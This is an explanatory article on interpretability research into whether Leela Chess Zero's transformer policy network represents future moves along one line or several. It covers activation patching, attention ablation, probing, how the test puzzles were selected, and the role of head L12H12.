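# Does Leela Chess Zero's policy network look ahead along one line or several?

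## Leela's policy network and the question about its look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short, is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search. For each position, the network produces a policy, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses both to explore possible continuations, often evaluating hundreds of positions before it chooses a move. With its search running, Leela competes with Stockfish to be the strongest chess engine.

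Leela's policy network plays well even without search. A bot on the chess site Lichess reached ratings above 2600 using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network, with one pass through the network per move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) places that clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs. People who play at this level look ahead by working out what they will do next if the opponent replies in a certain way. A network that picks its move in one pass has no obvious way to do this. It may have memorised a vast number of patterns that let it recognise good moves from the current position alone. Or training may have produced something like look-ahead inside the network, meaning that it represents specific future moves and uses them to choose the present one.

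Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in certain sharp tactical positions. Their running example is a puzzle in which White gives up a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. (They count each player's turn as one move, which chess programmers would call a "ply", so White makes the 1st and 3rd moves and Black the 2nd.) When the network chooses the knight move, it already holds information about the rook move.

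That result doesn't show whether the network looks ahead along one line or several. A human player who considers a sacrifice usually also considers a quieter move, follows both for a few turns, and picks the one that turns out better. Leela's policy network might do something similar, or it might follow up only the move it already favours. The experiments that revealed the rook on h4 would give much the same results either way.

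### The network

Jenner and colleagues studied a network named T82-768x15x24h. As the name indicates, it uses 768 numbers to describe each square of the board and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. They count about 109 million parameters, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) count about 95 million for the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

Leela's policy network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate running description of each one. Leela keeps one for each of the 64 squares of the board. Earlier Leela networks were convolutional, and each layer combined information only from neighbouring squares, so information needed many layers to cross the board. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) argues that the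 convolutional design suits chess badly because long-range interactions matter much more in chess than in Go. In a transformer, any square can receive information from any other within a single layer.

For each square, the input describes what stands on it and includes a fixed code that lists the squares some piece could reach from there in one move. The network turns this into 768 numbers per square, and each layer then computes an update and adds it to them. Researchers call these updated numbers the residual stream, and the numbers for a given square after a given layer are that square's activations. With 64 squares and 15 layers, there are 960 sets of activations to examine.

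Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between squares. In each attention head, every square produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of 32 numbers. The head compares one square's query with the keys of all 64 squares and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The square then receives a mix of all 64 values in proportion to these weights. So a large weight with g6 as the query and h4 as the key means that much of what this head writes to g6 comes from h4. One head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and the network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million in total. Smolgen, a module specific to Leela, adjusts the weights according to the whole position. This makes it harder to explain why a head attends where it does, but researchers can still inspect the weights.

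After the last layer, the policy head turns the 64 descriptions into scores for moves. From each square it computes one vector for the square's role as the start of a move (the source) and another for its role as the end (the target). The score, or logit, of a move from s to t is the product of two of these vectors:

z(s→t) = source(s) · target(t)

Pawn promotions need some extra computation. The policy head then discards illegal moves and applies the softmax function, which turns the remaining scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

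This arrangement makes look-ahead easier to find. The score of the knight move in the example depends only on the knight's starting square and g6. For the coming checkmate on h4 to raise that score, information about h4 has to reach one of these two squares before the last layer ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network would also store information about future moves on those moves' source or target squares, and they found it mainly on the target squares.

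The original network also receives the seven preceding positions of the game. Boards altered for experiments have no such history, so Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the network to work without it. They report that the copy plays as strongly as the original. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same copy. Sandmann and colleagues mostly worked with the original.

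### What the training rewards

The developers trained T82 on games that an earlier Leela model had played with its search switched on. At every turn, that search kept three numbers for each legal move a: the prior probability P(a) from the policy, the number of visits N(a) so far, and the average value Q(a) of all the positions it had evaluated after that move. At each step it followed the move with the highest

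Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

where c is a factor that grows slowly. Sandmann and colleagues set out the rule in full. Its effect is that moves with a high prior get looked at early. As a move collects visits, its second term shrinks, and a move whose continuations turn out badly loses out to others. At the end, the number of visits records how each first move fared once the search had examined what comes after it.

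These visit counts, divided by their total, are what the policy network learns to reproduce. Suppose the search spends 600 visits on a position (the budget in a later run whose games Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, used to train a newer Leela network), and that 420 go to one move, 150 to a second and 30 to a third. The target is then 70%, 25% and 5%. The training loss is the cross-entropy,

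loss = − Σ target(a) · ln p(a)

which is smallest when the network's probabilities p(a) equal the target. In this invented case the minimum is about 0.75. A network that named the right best move but gave it 98%, and the others 1% each, would have a loss of about 1.40.

So training rewards the network for predicting how a search would divide its visits among several first moves, not just for finding the best one. The search divides its visits after following each move, so the target summarizes a comparison between lines as one number per move. The network might predict these numbers better if it could compare lines itself, but this doesn't show that it does. Because the training data contain only the result of the comparison, the network could instead learn from millions of positions that a certain kind of quiet developing move tends to get a quarter of the visits, without working out a single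 continuation.

### Tools for looking inside

Most experiments on Leela's look-ahead change something inside the network and measure how the probability of a move changes. They express the probability p as log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, and about −2.2 at 10%. A log odds reduction is the amount by which an intervention lowers this number.

When Jenner and colleagues disturbed the 3rd move's target square in a middle layer, they found a mean reduction of 1.88 in log odds. A move at 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and log odds of 0, so this reduction lowers the log odds to −1.88. The new odds are e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, and the new probability is 0.153 / 1.153, about 13%. A reduction of 1.88 always divides the odds by about 6.6, so it takes a move from 90% to 58%, and one from 5% to 0.8%. The same reduction can therefore change the network's choice in some positions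 and have little effect in others.

A negative reduction means the move became more likely. This can happen even if the network computes nothing different about that move, because probabilities must sum to one. If two moves A and B share nearly all the probability, the log odds of A are close to the difference of their scores, z(A) − z(B). Lowering B's score by 1 therefore raises A's log odds by about 1, even if nothing inside the network connects A with B.

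Activation patching is the broadest of the methods. The experimenter makes a corrupted copy of a position by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece, a small change that spoils the best move. The experimenter runs the network on both boards, then runs it again on the original board with the activations of one square at one layer replaced by those from the corrupted board. If the probability of the best move drops, that square carried information at that layer that the output depended on and that differed between the two boards. Patching therefore cannot reveal information that is the same on both boards, and, as Cruz points out, it may miss effects that are spread over many parts of the network.

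Ablation is a cruder method, in which an experimenter sets part of the network to zero and observes how its output changes. Each attention weight controls how much information one square receives from another, so the experimenter can zero only the weight that links h4 to g6 in one head. In Leela, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) is the most prominent head that moves information from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st. Zeroing can disturb a network merely by putting it in a state that never occurs in normal play. Jenner and colleagues therefore compared the effect of removing the single weight between these two squares with the effect of removing the head's other 4,095 weights.

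Probing leaves the network's activations unchanged. The experimenter trains a small classifier to read some fact, such as the target square of the 3rd move, from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on positions it has not seen, the activations contain the fact in an accessible form. Some facts are easy to work out from the board, so the experimenter should compare the result with the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights. Even a good probe does not show whether the network uses the fact. Cruz found that probes could recover the opponent's moves in cases where patching did not show conclusively that the network's choice of move depended on them.

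### The best line and the favoured line

Every puzzle in the Lichess collection comes with a principal variation, the objectively best sequence of moves for both sides. Stronger engines establish it, and it does not depend on Leela. Leela's favoured line is the sequence that begins with the move to which the network finally gives the highest probability. Any sequence with a different first move is an alternative line, and it counts as rejected if that move ends up with a low probability.

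When the network solves a puzzle, the principal variation and the favoured line are the same. Jenner and colleagues made sure of this by keeping only puzzles in which Leela gives at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in the solution. They did this because they needed to know which future move to look for inside the network, and in a solved puzzle that move is given in the annotation. They wrote in the first version of their paper that look-ahead along some other line would be hard to demonstrate without knowing that line.

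The drawback of using solved puzzles is that they cannot distinguish between two descriptions of the network. It may represent the future moves of whichever line it is about to enter, or those of any line that looks strong. Only one line looks strong in these puzzles, so both descriptions predict a trace of the rook on h4.

When the network picks the wrong first move, its line differs from the principal variation. The principal variation is then a convenient alternative line to test for, because its moves are already recorded. If traces of its 3rd move turn up inside the network, they belong to a line that the network did not choose in the end. Sandmann and colleagues studied failures of this kind. Cruz instead looked for positions with two roughly equal continuations, where the network gives each first move a probability of around one half. The second-ranked line in these positions is also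 a different line with known moves, though it is hardly a rejected one.

### Four claims about alternative lines

"The network considers several lines" can mean at least four things, some much stronger than others. A made-up position helps distinguish them. White can play the knight to g6 and then the rook to h4, or the queen to d7 and then the other rook to c8. The network prefers the knight move.

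The weakest claim is that the network gives probability to several first moves, for example 20% to the queen move. This is true of any policy of this type, even one with random weights, because a softmax never gives a legal move exactly zero probability. Even an equal split between two moves would show only that their scores were equal, not that the network had computed anything about later positions, such as one with a rook on c8.

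A stronger claim is that the network encodes future moves of the alternative line. The middle-layer activations would then contain the information that the rook goes to c8 after the queen goes to d7. In positions where the network goes on to play the knight move, a probe given the activations of d7 and each candidate square would pick out c8 far more often than the same probe on a random network. However, c8 might also stand out because it is a weak point in Black's position, which is worth representing whatever White plays. It is part of the line only if its representation is linked to the queen move.

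The next claim is that these future moves affect the output. If they do, patching c8 with activations from a board where the rook move no longer works should lower the queen move's probability. Cutting the attention weight that carries information from c8 to d7 should have a similar effect. The knight move's probability would rise at the same time, but this adds little evidence, since it has to rise whenever the probability of its main rival falls. The same would happen in a network that scored every move in isolation.

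The strongest claim is that the network works out the consequences of two or more first moves and chooses between them by the result. Jenner and colleagues call this search. If the claim is true, the score of the knight move must reflect the position after the rook reaches h4, the score of the queen move must reflect the position after the other rook reaches c8, and the network must choose the move that leads to the better position. A test would alter the board to change a line's outcome while keeping its moves the same. If the rook on c8 now gives mate instead of only winning a pawn, the queen move should score higher than any rival that doesn't lead to mate. If the same rook move now wins nothing, the queen move's score should fall, even though the rook can still go to c8.

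The network could compare the two lines without exchanging information directly between them. It could assess each line separately and let the softmax rank the results, which would still count as long as the separate scores reflected the outcomes. Finding an attention head that moved information from c8, where one line ends, to g6, where the other starts, would be striking, but the claim can be true without it. However, a score based on outcomes may be hard to distinguish from one based on a well-learned pattern ("a rook can land on c8, so the queen move is worth more"), because both may respond in the same way to most interventions.

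Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation of their work that "we do not test whether Leela compares multiple different lines of play". In a 2024 LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, Erik Jenner says he strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare several lines, and mentions anecdotal evidence that proved hard to turn into systematic experiments. A commenter on the post thought this likely because networks tend to have computing power to spare, and one that can follow a single line should be able to follow several in parallel.

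Jenner also describes another possibility, in which the network might examine one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, fall back on a safe move that it picks by rule of thumb. In the made-up position, this network would follow the knight sacrifice to its end, find that the mate does not work, and play the queen move because queen moves of that sort are usually sound. The future moves of the rejected line would have affected its choice, but it would not have looked ahead from the queen move. So even solid evidence that the network looks ahead along a line it rejects would not show that it compares lines, unless there is evidence that it also looks ahead from the move it plays.

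## How the test puzzles were chosen and what they leave out

An experiment can find look-ahead along a second line only in positions that contain a second line worth following. Most of the evidence about Leela's policy network comes from about 22,500 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues assembled in 2024, choosing them to have just one line to look for. Cruz used the same set to study lines of three and five moves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the selection with the original network and got a similar set of 23,601 puzzles.

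### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

The selection began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from games between people. In each puzzle the player to move has an advantage, and only one move keeps it. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles whose solution has at least three moves, because a shorter solution has no second move by the player who starts. Most solutions have exactly three.

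Many of these puzzles are easy. If White can simply take an undefended queen, a network can find the capture without look-ahead, so we would learn little from experiments on that position. Lichess rates its puzzles by how well people do on them, but a puzzle that is hard for people may be easy for a network. To remove easy puzzles, the researchers used Little Demon 2, a much weaker convolutional Leela network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as the full network. They dropped every puzzle in which Little Demon 2 gave the correct move more than a small probability, which removed most of the 900,000 puzzles.

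The remaining puzzles are hard for a small network, which makes look-ahead more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The full network might solve them without looking ahead, because it has room for far more patterns. In *38.3*, a short podcast episode about the 2024 paper, Jenner told the host, Filan, that some of the remaining puzzles show no effect in the experiments. He had looked at some of these by hand and thought he could explain them away, but he granted that this might not convince readers.

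The researchers checked that the full network gives at least 50% to each of the player's moves by playing out the solution and running the network afresh at each turn. In the running example, it must give at least 50% to the knight move now, and at least 50% to the rook move once Black has taken the knight. The second probability shows only that the network finds the mate when it is one move away. The experiments have to establish whether the network already represents the mate two moves earlier.

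In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues add a reason for leaving out puzzles the network failed to solve. They note that a puzzle has only one right line, but when the network fails, it may be following any of many wrong ones.

The last condition was that Little Demon 2 had to give a high probability to the opponent's reply in the solution, so that the reply was obvious even to a weak player. Without this condition, the 3rd move would depend on which reply the opponent chose, and no probe could predict it well from the starting position.

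Published accounts give different cutoffs for the weak network, Little Demon 2. According to Jenner and colleagues, it may give at most 10% to any of the player's moves and must give at least 50% to the reply. Cruz reports the 2024 values as 5% for the player's move and 70% for the reply, as do Sandmann and colleagues, who apply the 5% limit only to the first move. Both later papers reused material from the 2024 project, so 5% and 70% are probably the values used for the published dataset. Either set of cutoffs selects much the same kind of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues say they chose their cutoffs by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve their results.

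### Making the corrupted positions

To find a corrupted board for each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues wrote a program that tries every way of adding or removing one pawn or moving one non-pawn piece. After the program discards illegal positions, a typical puzzle still has a few hundred candidates.

Most candidates are of no use. If the program moves White's knight to the far side of the board, the knight can no longer reach g6, and patching would mainly reveal where the network stores the knight's position. The researchers wanted changes that spoil the best move for a subtle reason, so they applied three tests:

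- The full network's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%. It started at 50% or more, so its log odds fall by at least 2.2.
- The weak network's log odds for the same move may fall by at most 0.2, for example from 4% to 3.3%. This removes boards with an obvious problem, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece would land.
- The position must not become much better for the player according to the network's value output. The program discards a board if the chance of winning minus the chance of losing rises by more than 0.1. Such changes often work by creating an excellent new move, for example by putting the opponent's queen where White can take it.

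The program picks the passing board that least changes the weak network's probabilities across all moves. It measures the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the running example, the altered square is h6, on the same file as the rook's target square h4.

Using a version of this procedure, Sandmann and colleagues found a suitable board for 87.6% of their solved puzzles. They then excluded puzzles in which the altered square was also the target of a move in the solution, or in which a later move returned to the first move's target square, because patching could not separate the effects in those cases. That left 12,080 puzzles, about half of those solved.

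These corrupted boards work well for finding the solution's line, but they can cause a second line to be missed. Suppose that in the earlier made-up position, the network follows both the knight sacrifice and the line with the queen on d7 and the other rook on c8. A change that spoils the mate on h4 may not affect the queen line. The activations on c8 would then hardly differ between the two boards, so patching would make c8 look unimportant even though the network followed a line ending there. Weak effects on squares outside the solution are therefore not evidence against look-ahead along other lines.

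The third test removes many boards on which the original move is no longer the top choice because another move has improved. On many of these boards, that other move is probably just an obvious capture, but the rest might have shown how the network weighs one line against another.

### Positions the filter removes

Lichess requires each puzzle to have a single winning move, so positions with two equally good first moves are missing. The 50% cutoff makes the remaining puzzles more one-sided. In Sandmann and colleagues' solved puzzles, the network gives the correct move a median probability of 79.5%, so in half of them the other legal moves get a combined probability of about 20% or less.

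The training target is even more one-sided. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on these puzzles with the settings that had produced the network's training data, and the resulting target gave the correct move 95.3% on average. The network could match such a target quite well by predicting a single move. Considering several moves would help more in positions where the search divides its visits more evenly, as in the earlier example with 70%, 25% and 5%, but few such positions pass the filter.

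Filan asked Jenner about positions where White can force mate by starting with either the knight or the rook. Jenner said his group had tried a few puzzles with two winning first moves. When they intervened on one of the moves, the network's evaluation stayed high. When they intervened on both, it fell by more than would be expected from the two separate effects, as if the network needed only one of the moves to work. This is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of unpublished cases in which the two lines ended in much the same way. It also concerns the network's evaluation, not its choice of move. The group dropped the idea because they saw no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically. Cruz later collected 609 puzzles with two good lines.

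The filter also removes positions where the opponent has several good replies, and it does so by design, as Jenner confirmed to Filan.

To see what this leaves untested, consider how a search would value a first move a. The opponent picks the reply b that is worst for the player, and the player then picks the best follow-up c:

V(a) = min_b max_c v(a, b, c)

Here v is the value of the position after all three moves. If there is only one sensible reply and one winning follow-up, the minimum and the maximum each have a single serious candidate, and V(a) is the value at the end of one line. A network could get this value right without comparing two replies.

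Suppose instead that Black could take the knight on g6 with either of two pawns, and that the rook move gives mate after only one of the captures. White should then sacrifice the knight only if White also has a good answer to the other capture. A network that follows a single line might find the mate and sacrifice the knight even when the other capture leaves White losing. Positions like this would test whether Leela's policy network looks ahead along several lines that share a first move, but the set excludes them if Little Demon 2 splits its probability evenly between the two captures. The 2024 set was not built to test look-ahead that branches at the opponent's reply, or the separate ability to compare first moves.

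Some branching may remain, because the filter relies on how highly a weak network, Little Demon 2, rates the reply. A puzzle can stay in the set when the opponent has a second good defence, if Little Demon 2 rates that defence poorly. The filter also removes puzzles where the opponent's only good reply is hard to find. The replies in the set are therefore obvious, and usually but not always forced.

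Quiet positions are absent too, because Lichess selects positions where one move matters a great deal. Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they point out that people also judge many positions without calculating. It is hard to guess whether the network would follow more or fewer lines in quiet positions. Several moves are often close in value there, so comparing them might help, but rules of thumb may also be good enough.

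The test set also leaves out puzzles that the network fails. Sandmann and colleagues later studied 8,648 such puzzles, in which the correct move ranks first at some middle layer but not in the final output.

So an experiment on the 2024 set can confirm look-ahead along the solution's line. If researchers find no look-ahead along other lines, the puzzles may have had no other line worth following, or the researchers may not have known where to look.

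### The skew towards sacrifices

In 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move. Filtering raises the share to 83%. Jenner and colleagues explain that the player often sacrifices a piece which the opponent then takes, as in the running example, and that the weak network may find such puzzles especially hard. The condition on the opponent's reply probably adds to the skew, since taking a piece that has just moved within reach is a very obvious reply.

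A shared target square is only a rough sign of a sacrifice, because an even exchange of pieces also has one. In a separate sample of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found a sacrifice in 26% of those the network solved. That is well below 47%, but the two samples are not directly comparable.

The skew matters more because the network treats the two groups of puzzles differently. Jenner and colleagues split their results and found generally much stronger effects where the 1st and 2nd target squares are the same. In most experiments, the smaller group, where those squares differ, shows the same pattern more weakly. L12H12 is the exception. In the smaller group, cutting this head's link from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's has less effect than cutting its other 4,095 links together, the opposite of the result for the full set. The researchers suggest that L12H12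 may have a different function in these positions.

They also considered whether the 2nd move's target square might take over the role of the 1st move's target square when the two squares differ. This seems unlikely, because cutting the link from the 3rd move's target square to the 2nd's had even less effect.

Cruz found a similar difference after sorting the puzzles by the pattern of their target squares. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the 3rd lands on another, while in a 123 puzzle all three land on different squares. Patching the 3rd move's target square has a stronger effect in 112 puzzles than in 123 ones. L12H12 stands out among the heads in the 112 group, but no head has a strong effect in the 123 group.

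Averages over the full set can hide a difference between the two groups. Because 83% of the puzzles are in one group, the overall average would be only 17% lower than that group's average even if the effect were absent in the other.

Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations: sacrifices may be more interesting to the network, or some of the parts they identified may be specialised for sacrifices. The second would make alternative lines harder to find. The main alternative to a sacrifice is often a quieter move that gives up no material, and the network may use other parts to follow that line, if it follows it at all. An experiment that looked for the line only through L12H12 could then miss it.

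## Squares that store the moves of the solution

Jenner and colleagues patched every square at every layer, one at a time, to find where the network stores the information behind its choice. They measured how far each patch lowered the log odds of the correct move.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

In the running example (knight to g6, pawn takes, rook to h4 mate), the corrupted board differs from the original at h6. In an early layer, patching h6 has the largest effect. This is almost inevitable, because before the first layer the two boards' activations differ only at h6, so patching that square there would turn the whole run into the corrupted run. Under the selection rule for corrupted boards, this would lower the log odds of the knight move by at least 2.2.

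In the middle layers, h4, where the rook would land two moves later, has the largest effect on the knight move. By then attention has spread the consequences of the change at h6 across the board, so the activations on many squares differ between the two runs, but most of these differences hardly affect the knight move. In the late layers, g6 has the largest effect. This is unsurprising too, because g6 is one of the two squares the policy head uses to score the knight move.

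The three patches probably intercept the same information at different points in the network. The evidence for look-ahead comes from the middle point, where h4 matters more than other squares. If the network judged the knight move by the surroundings of g6, it could have taken the information it needed directly from h6, and there would be no reason for h4 to matter more.

The averages over the whole dataset follow the same sequence. The mean reduction of 1.88 for the 3rd move's target square comes from layer 10. After layer 12, the 1st move's target square dominates, and attention head L12H12 seems partly responsible for the shift.

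Jenner and colleagues give the average as 1.88 ± 0.04, where the margin is two standard errors. Individual puzzles must vary widely around that average. A standard error of 0.02 implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 if the average covers 12,000 puzzles, or about 3 if it covers all 22,500, and both are larger than the average itself. In some puzzles the 3rd move's target square must matter far more than average, and in many others it may matter little or not at all.

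Sandmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with the original network on their 12,080 solved puzzles. They grouped the 3rd move's target square with the targets of all later moves and took the largest effect in the group, so their curve may reflect later moves as well as the 3rd. A corrupted board has no game history, so they gave it the history of the unaltered board. They got similar results when they filled the history with copies of the current position, and when they used the fine-tuned copy of the network. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to come from the fine-tuning.

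Jenner and colleagues repeated their measurements with the value output, using the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move, and got similar results overall. The effect is therefore not specific to the policy head. The value head reads all 64 squares, so its design gives no special role to the squares of any particular move.

Patching shows that the choice depends on something stored at h4, but it doesn't show what. The activations there might encode "the rook goes to h4 on the 3rd move", or a simpler fact about the current board, such as "a rook on h4 would give check and Black could not block it". Either fact could differ between the two boards and make the knight move look better, so other methods are needed to identify what h4 stores.

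### What the other 61 squares could hide

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues looked at every square except the altered one and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves, which normally leaves 61. For each puzzle they took the largest reduction from patching any one of these squares, then averaged these maxima over the puzzles. At layer 10 the average was 0.55, less than a third of the 1.88 for the 3rd move's target square.

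This baseline is hard to beat because the largest of 61 numbers tends to be high just by chance. If the effects were pure noise, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.24, any given square would average zero, but the largest of the 61 would average about 0.56. The baseline can also use a different square in each puzzle, chosen after the effects are known, whereas the annotation fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance.

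Because we took the maximum over the 61 squares, the average reduction at layer 10 cannot exceed 0.55, whichever of them we pick in each puzzle. This includes squares on an alternative line, such as d7 and c8 in the queen line of the earlier made-up position. So if the network stores alternative lines on such squares, patching one of them does not, on average, make the correct move much less likely.

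If the network treats the queen line as a rival to the knight sacrifice, a patch that spoils the rook move to c8 should make the knight move *more* likely, so the reduction would be negative. The baseline is the maximum reduction across squares, so as long as another square has a positive value, it would be the same whether patching c8 had an effect of −1 or none.

Even a fully successful patch would produce a small number in these puzzles, because the correct move already has most of the probability. Say the network gives the correct knight move 80%, the queen move 10% and all other moves 10% together. If a patch removed the queen move and left the other scores unchanged, the knight move's odds would rise from 4 to 8, a log-odds reduction of −0.69.

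A rival move shows up in this measure only in the last layer, where Cruz noticed that the effect of the remaining squares rises markedly. The square responsible was usually the target of the network's preferred first move on the corrupted board. This probably has little to do with look-ahead. The activations on that square are nearly ready for the policy head by then, so copying them into the original run gives the rival move a high score and makes the correct move less likely.

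The low baseline is therefore good evidence that the 3rd move's target square is special, but weak evidence about alternative lines. Cruz later ran a better test, which measured the odds of the alternative move itself in puzzles where its follow-up is known.

### No comparable effect for the opponent's reply

If the network follows the solution move by move, we might expect it to store the opponent's reply, the 2nd move, as well. In most puzzles the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, so a patch cannot separate their effects. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked at puzzles where the two squares differ, and still did not find the 2nd move's target square comparable in importance to the 3rd's. Cruz sorted the puzzles into finer groups and found none in which a separate target square of the 2nd or 4th move had a significant direct effect.

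Jenner and colleagues say they are unsure why, but suggest two reasons. The first is that the reply is usually obvious in their dataset. The second is that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move any worse. In the earlier formula, the value V(a) of a first move is a minimum over the opponent's replies, so removing the best reply can only raise V(a) or leave it unchanged. If a patch made the network overlook the pawn's capture on g6, the knight move would look at least as safe as before. The log odds of the correct move would not fall, even if the network had fully represented the capture before the patch.

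The choice of corrupted boards may also contribute. The program searches for subtle changes, so in many puzzles the same capture is probably available on both boards, which leaves little for the patch to replace.

Probes find the opponent's moves in the network's activations even though patching does not, so patching could miss the moves of a second line for similar reasons.

Patching the squares that pieces start from has little effect either. Cruz divided one large group of puzzles by how the starting squares coincide with each other and with the target squares, and patching the starting squares had no significant effect in any subgroup. Jenner and colleagues don't know why the network seems to use mainly target squares. If it stores alternative lines in the same way, information about them should be on the squares where their moves land.

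### The 5th and 7th moves

Many solutions continue past the 3rd move. To compare them, Cruz extends labels such as 112 and 123 to longer solutions, giving each move one digit and numbering the target squares in order of first appearance. An M in front marks a puzzle that ends in mate, and an N marks one that doesn't, so the running example is an M112 puzzle. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, does so again on a second square, and the player's 5th move lands on a third. Two sacrifices in a row would give this label.

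Cruz also describes three consecutive moves (player, opponent, player) with three letters, one for each move's destination square. Moves to the same square share a letter. In the pattern AAC, the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere. In ABC, all three squares differ. In ACC, the opponent moves to a new square and the player captures there.

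Patching the 5th move's target square has a noticeable effect in most groups of five-move puzzles. The size of the effect depends on the pattern of the last three moves. It is strong in 11223 puzzles (AAC), moderate in 11234 puzzles (ABC) and barely visible in 11233 puzzles (ACC). Cruz found the same order for the 3rd move in three-move puzzles and proposed it as a general rule. The table shows how well the rule holds in some of his comparisons.

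| Move patched | ACC group | ABC group | AAC group | Order of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd of 3 | 122 | 123 | 112 | ACC < ABC < AAC |
| 5th of 5 | 11233 | 11234 | 11223 | ACC < ABC < AAC |
| 5th of 5 | 12344 | 12345 | 12334 | ACC < ABC < AAC |
| 7th of 7 | 1123344 | 1123345 | 1123334 | ACC < ABC, with AAC about equal to ABC |
| 7th of 7 | 1123455 | 1123456 | 1123445 | ACC < ABC, with AAC about equal to ABC |
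| 3rd of 5 | 12223 | 12334 | 11223 | all about equal |

The rule holds for the last move of three-move and five-move puzzles. For the 7th move it holds only in part, because the difference between AAC and ABC disappears. It can also fail for a move in the middle of a solution, as the last row shows. In all three groups in that row, the last three moves follow the AAC pattern, so the network's choice may depend mainly on the 5th move's target square and less on the 3rd move's. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the rule.

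Cruz derived the rule from the same plots that support it, so it is better read as a summary of the data than as a confirmed prediction. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as how often they end in mate or the correct move's initial probability. He kept only groups with at least 50 puzzles, so some possible patterns remain untested. It is also unclear why ACC comes last. The opponent's move may determine where the player's capture will take place, in which case storing information on that square before that move may be of little use.

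If the rule is roughly right, it suggests that the network handles the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves similarly. The arrangement of the squares would then matter more than how far ahead the move is.

The 7th move seems to be near the limit of the network's lookahead. For puzzles in the 1123456 group, Cruz describes the effect of patching the move's target square as "non-negligible but relatively small". He reports small effects for most other groups of seven-move puzzles, though their size varies considerably. His summary that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead" counts the present move as the first, which makes the lookahead sound longer than it is. The 7th move is the player's fourth, and six turns separate it from the current position.

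The seven-move puzzles come from a separate set of about 2,200, which Cruz selected with looser filters because long solutions are rare. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and its probability for the reply was no longer restricted. The full network had to give each of the first three moves at least 50%, but the later moves had no minimum. So in some of these puzzles the network may favor a different 5th or 7th move from the annotated one, or a different reply along the way. It could look somewhat further ahead in fully forced lines than these averages suggest.

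### Depth along a line and breadth across lines

These results all concern depth, meaning how many turns ahead the network follows a line. Whether it follows several lines is a question of breadth. A human player can follow a long series of checks without considering any other first move, or compare three quiet moves while looking only one reply ahead. Similarly, a network could represent a rook move six turns away and still store nothing about the second-best first move.

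The network's ability to look deeper along one line makes it a little more plausible that it also looks along others. If it can apply much the same mechanism to moves 1 to 3 and to moves 3 to 5 of one solution, it might also apply it to the first three moves of another line. Those moves would usually involve different squares, and a transformer processes all squares in parallel. But the network could just as well use the mechanism only for the line it already favours. The longer puzzles don't show which is true, because each has only one line whose squares are known.

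## Attention heads that link future moves to the present one

In the running example, the mate on h4 can raise the knight move's score only if attention carries information from h4 to g6 or to the knight's starting square, either directly or through other squares. To find the heads that do this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the output of each of the network's 360 heads, one at a time, with that head's output on the corrupted board. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect on the correct move than patching any other head.

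### The link from h4 to g6

For a receiving square i and a sending square j, an attention head computes the following, apart from a constant scale factor:

score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) + smolgen(i, j)

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

copied to i = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · value(j)

The 64 weights for one receiving square form a row. In the example, the important weight is the h4 entry in the g6 row. The head can pass on only part of what the network stores at h4, because it reduces 768 numbers to a value vector of 32.

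In 29.8% of the 22,500 puzzles (about 6,700), the largest of the 4,096 attention weights in L12H12 is the one that links the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, we would expect this in about five puzzles.

A large weight shows that the head copies a lot from h4 to g6, but the choice of move may not depend on it. To test this, Jenner and colleagues set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing all of the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect, except in the minority of puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. So where L12H12 affects the correct move, it seems to do so mostly through this one link.

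The link also fits the patching results, in which the most important square shifts from h4 to g6 around layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", since the 3rd move comes later in the game.

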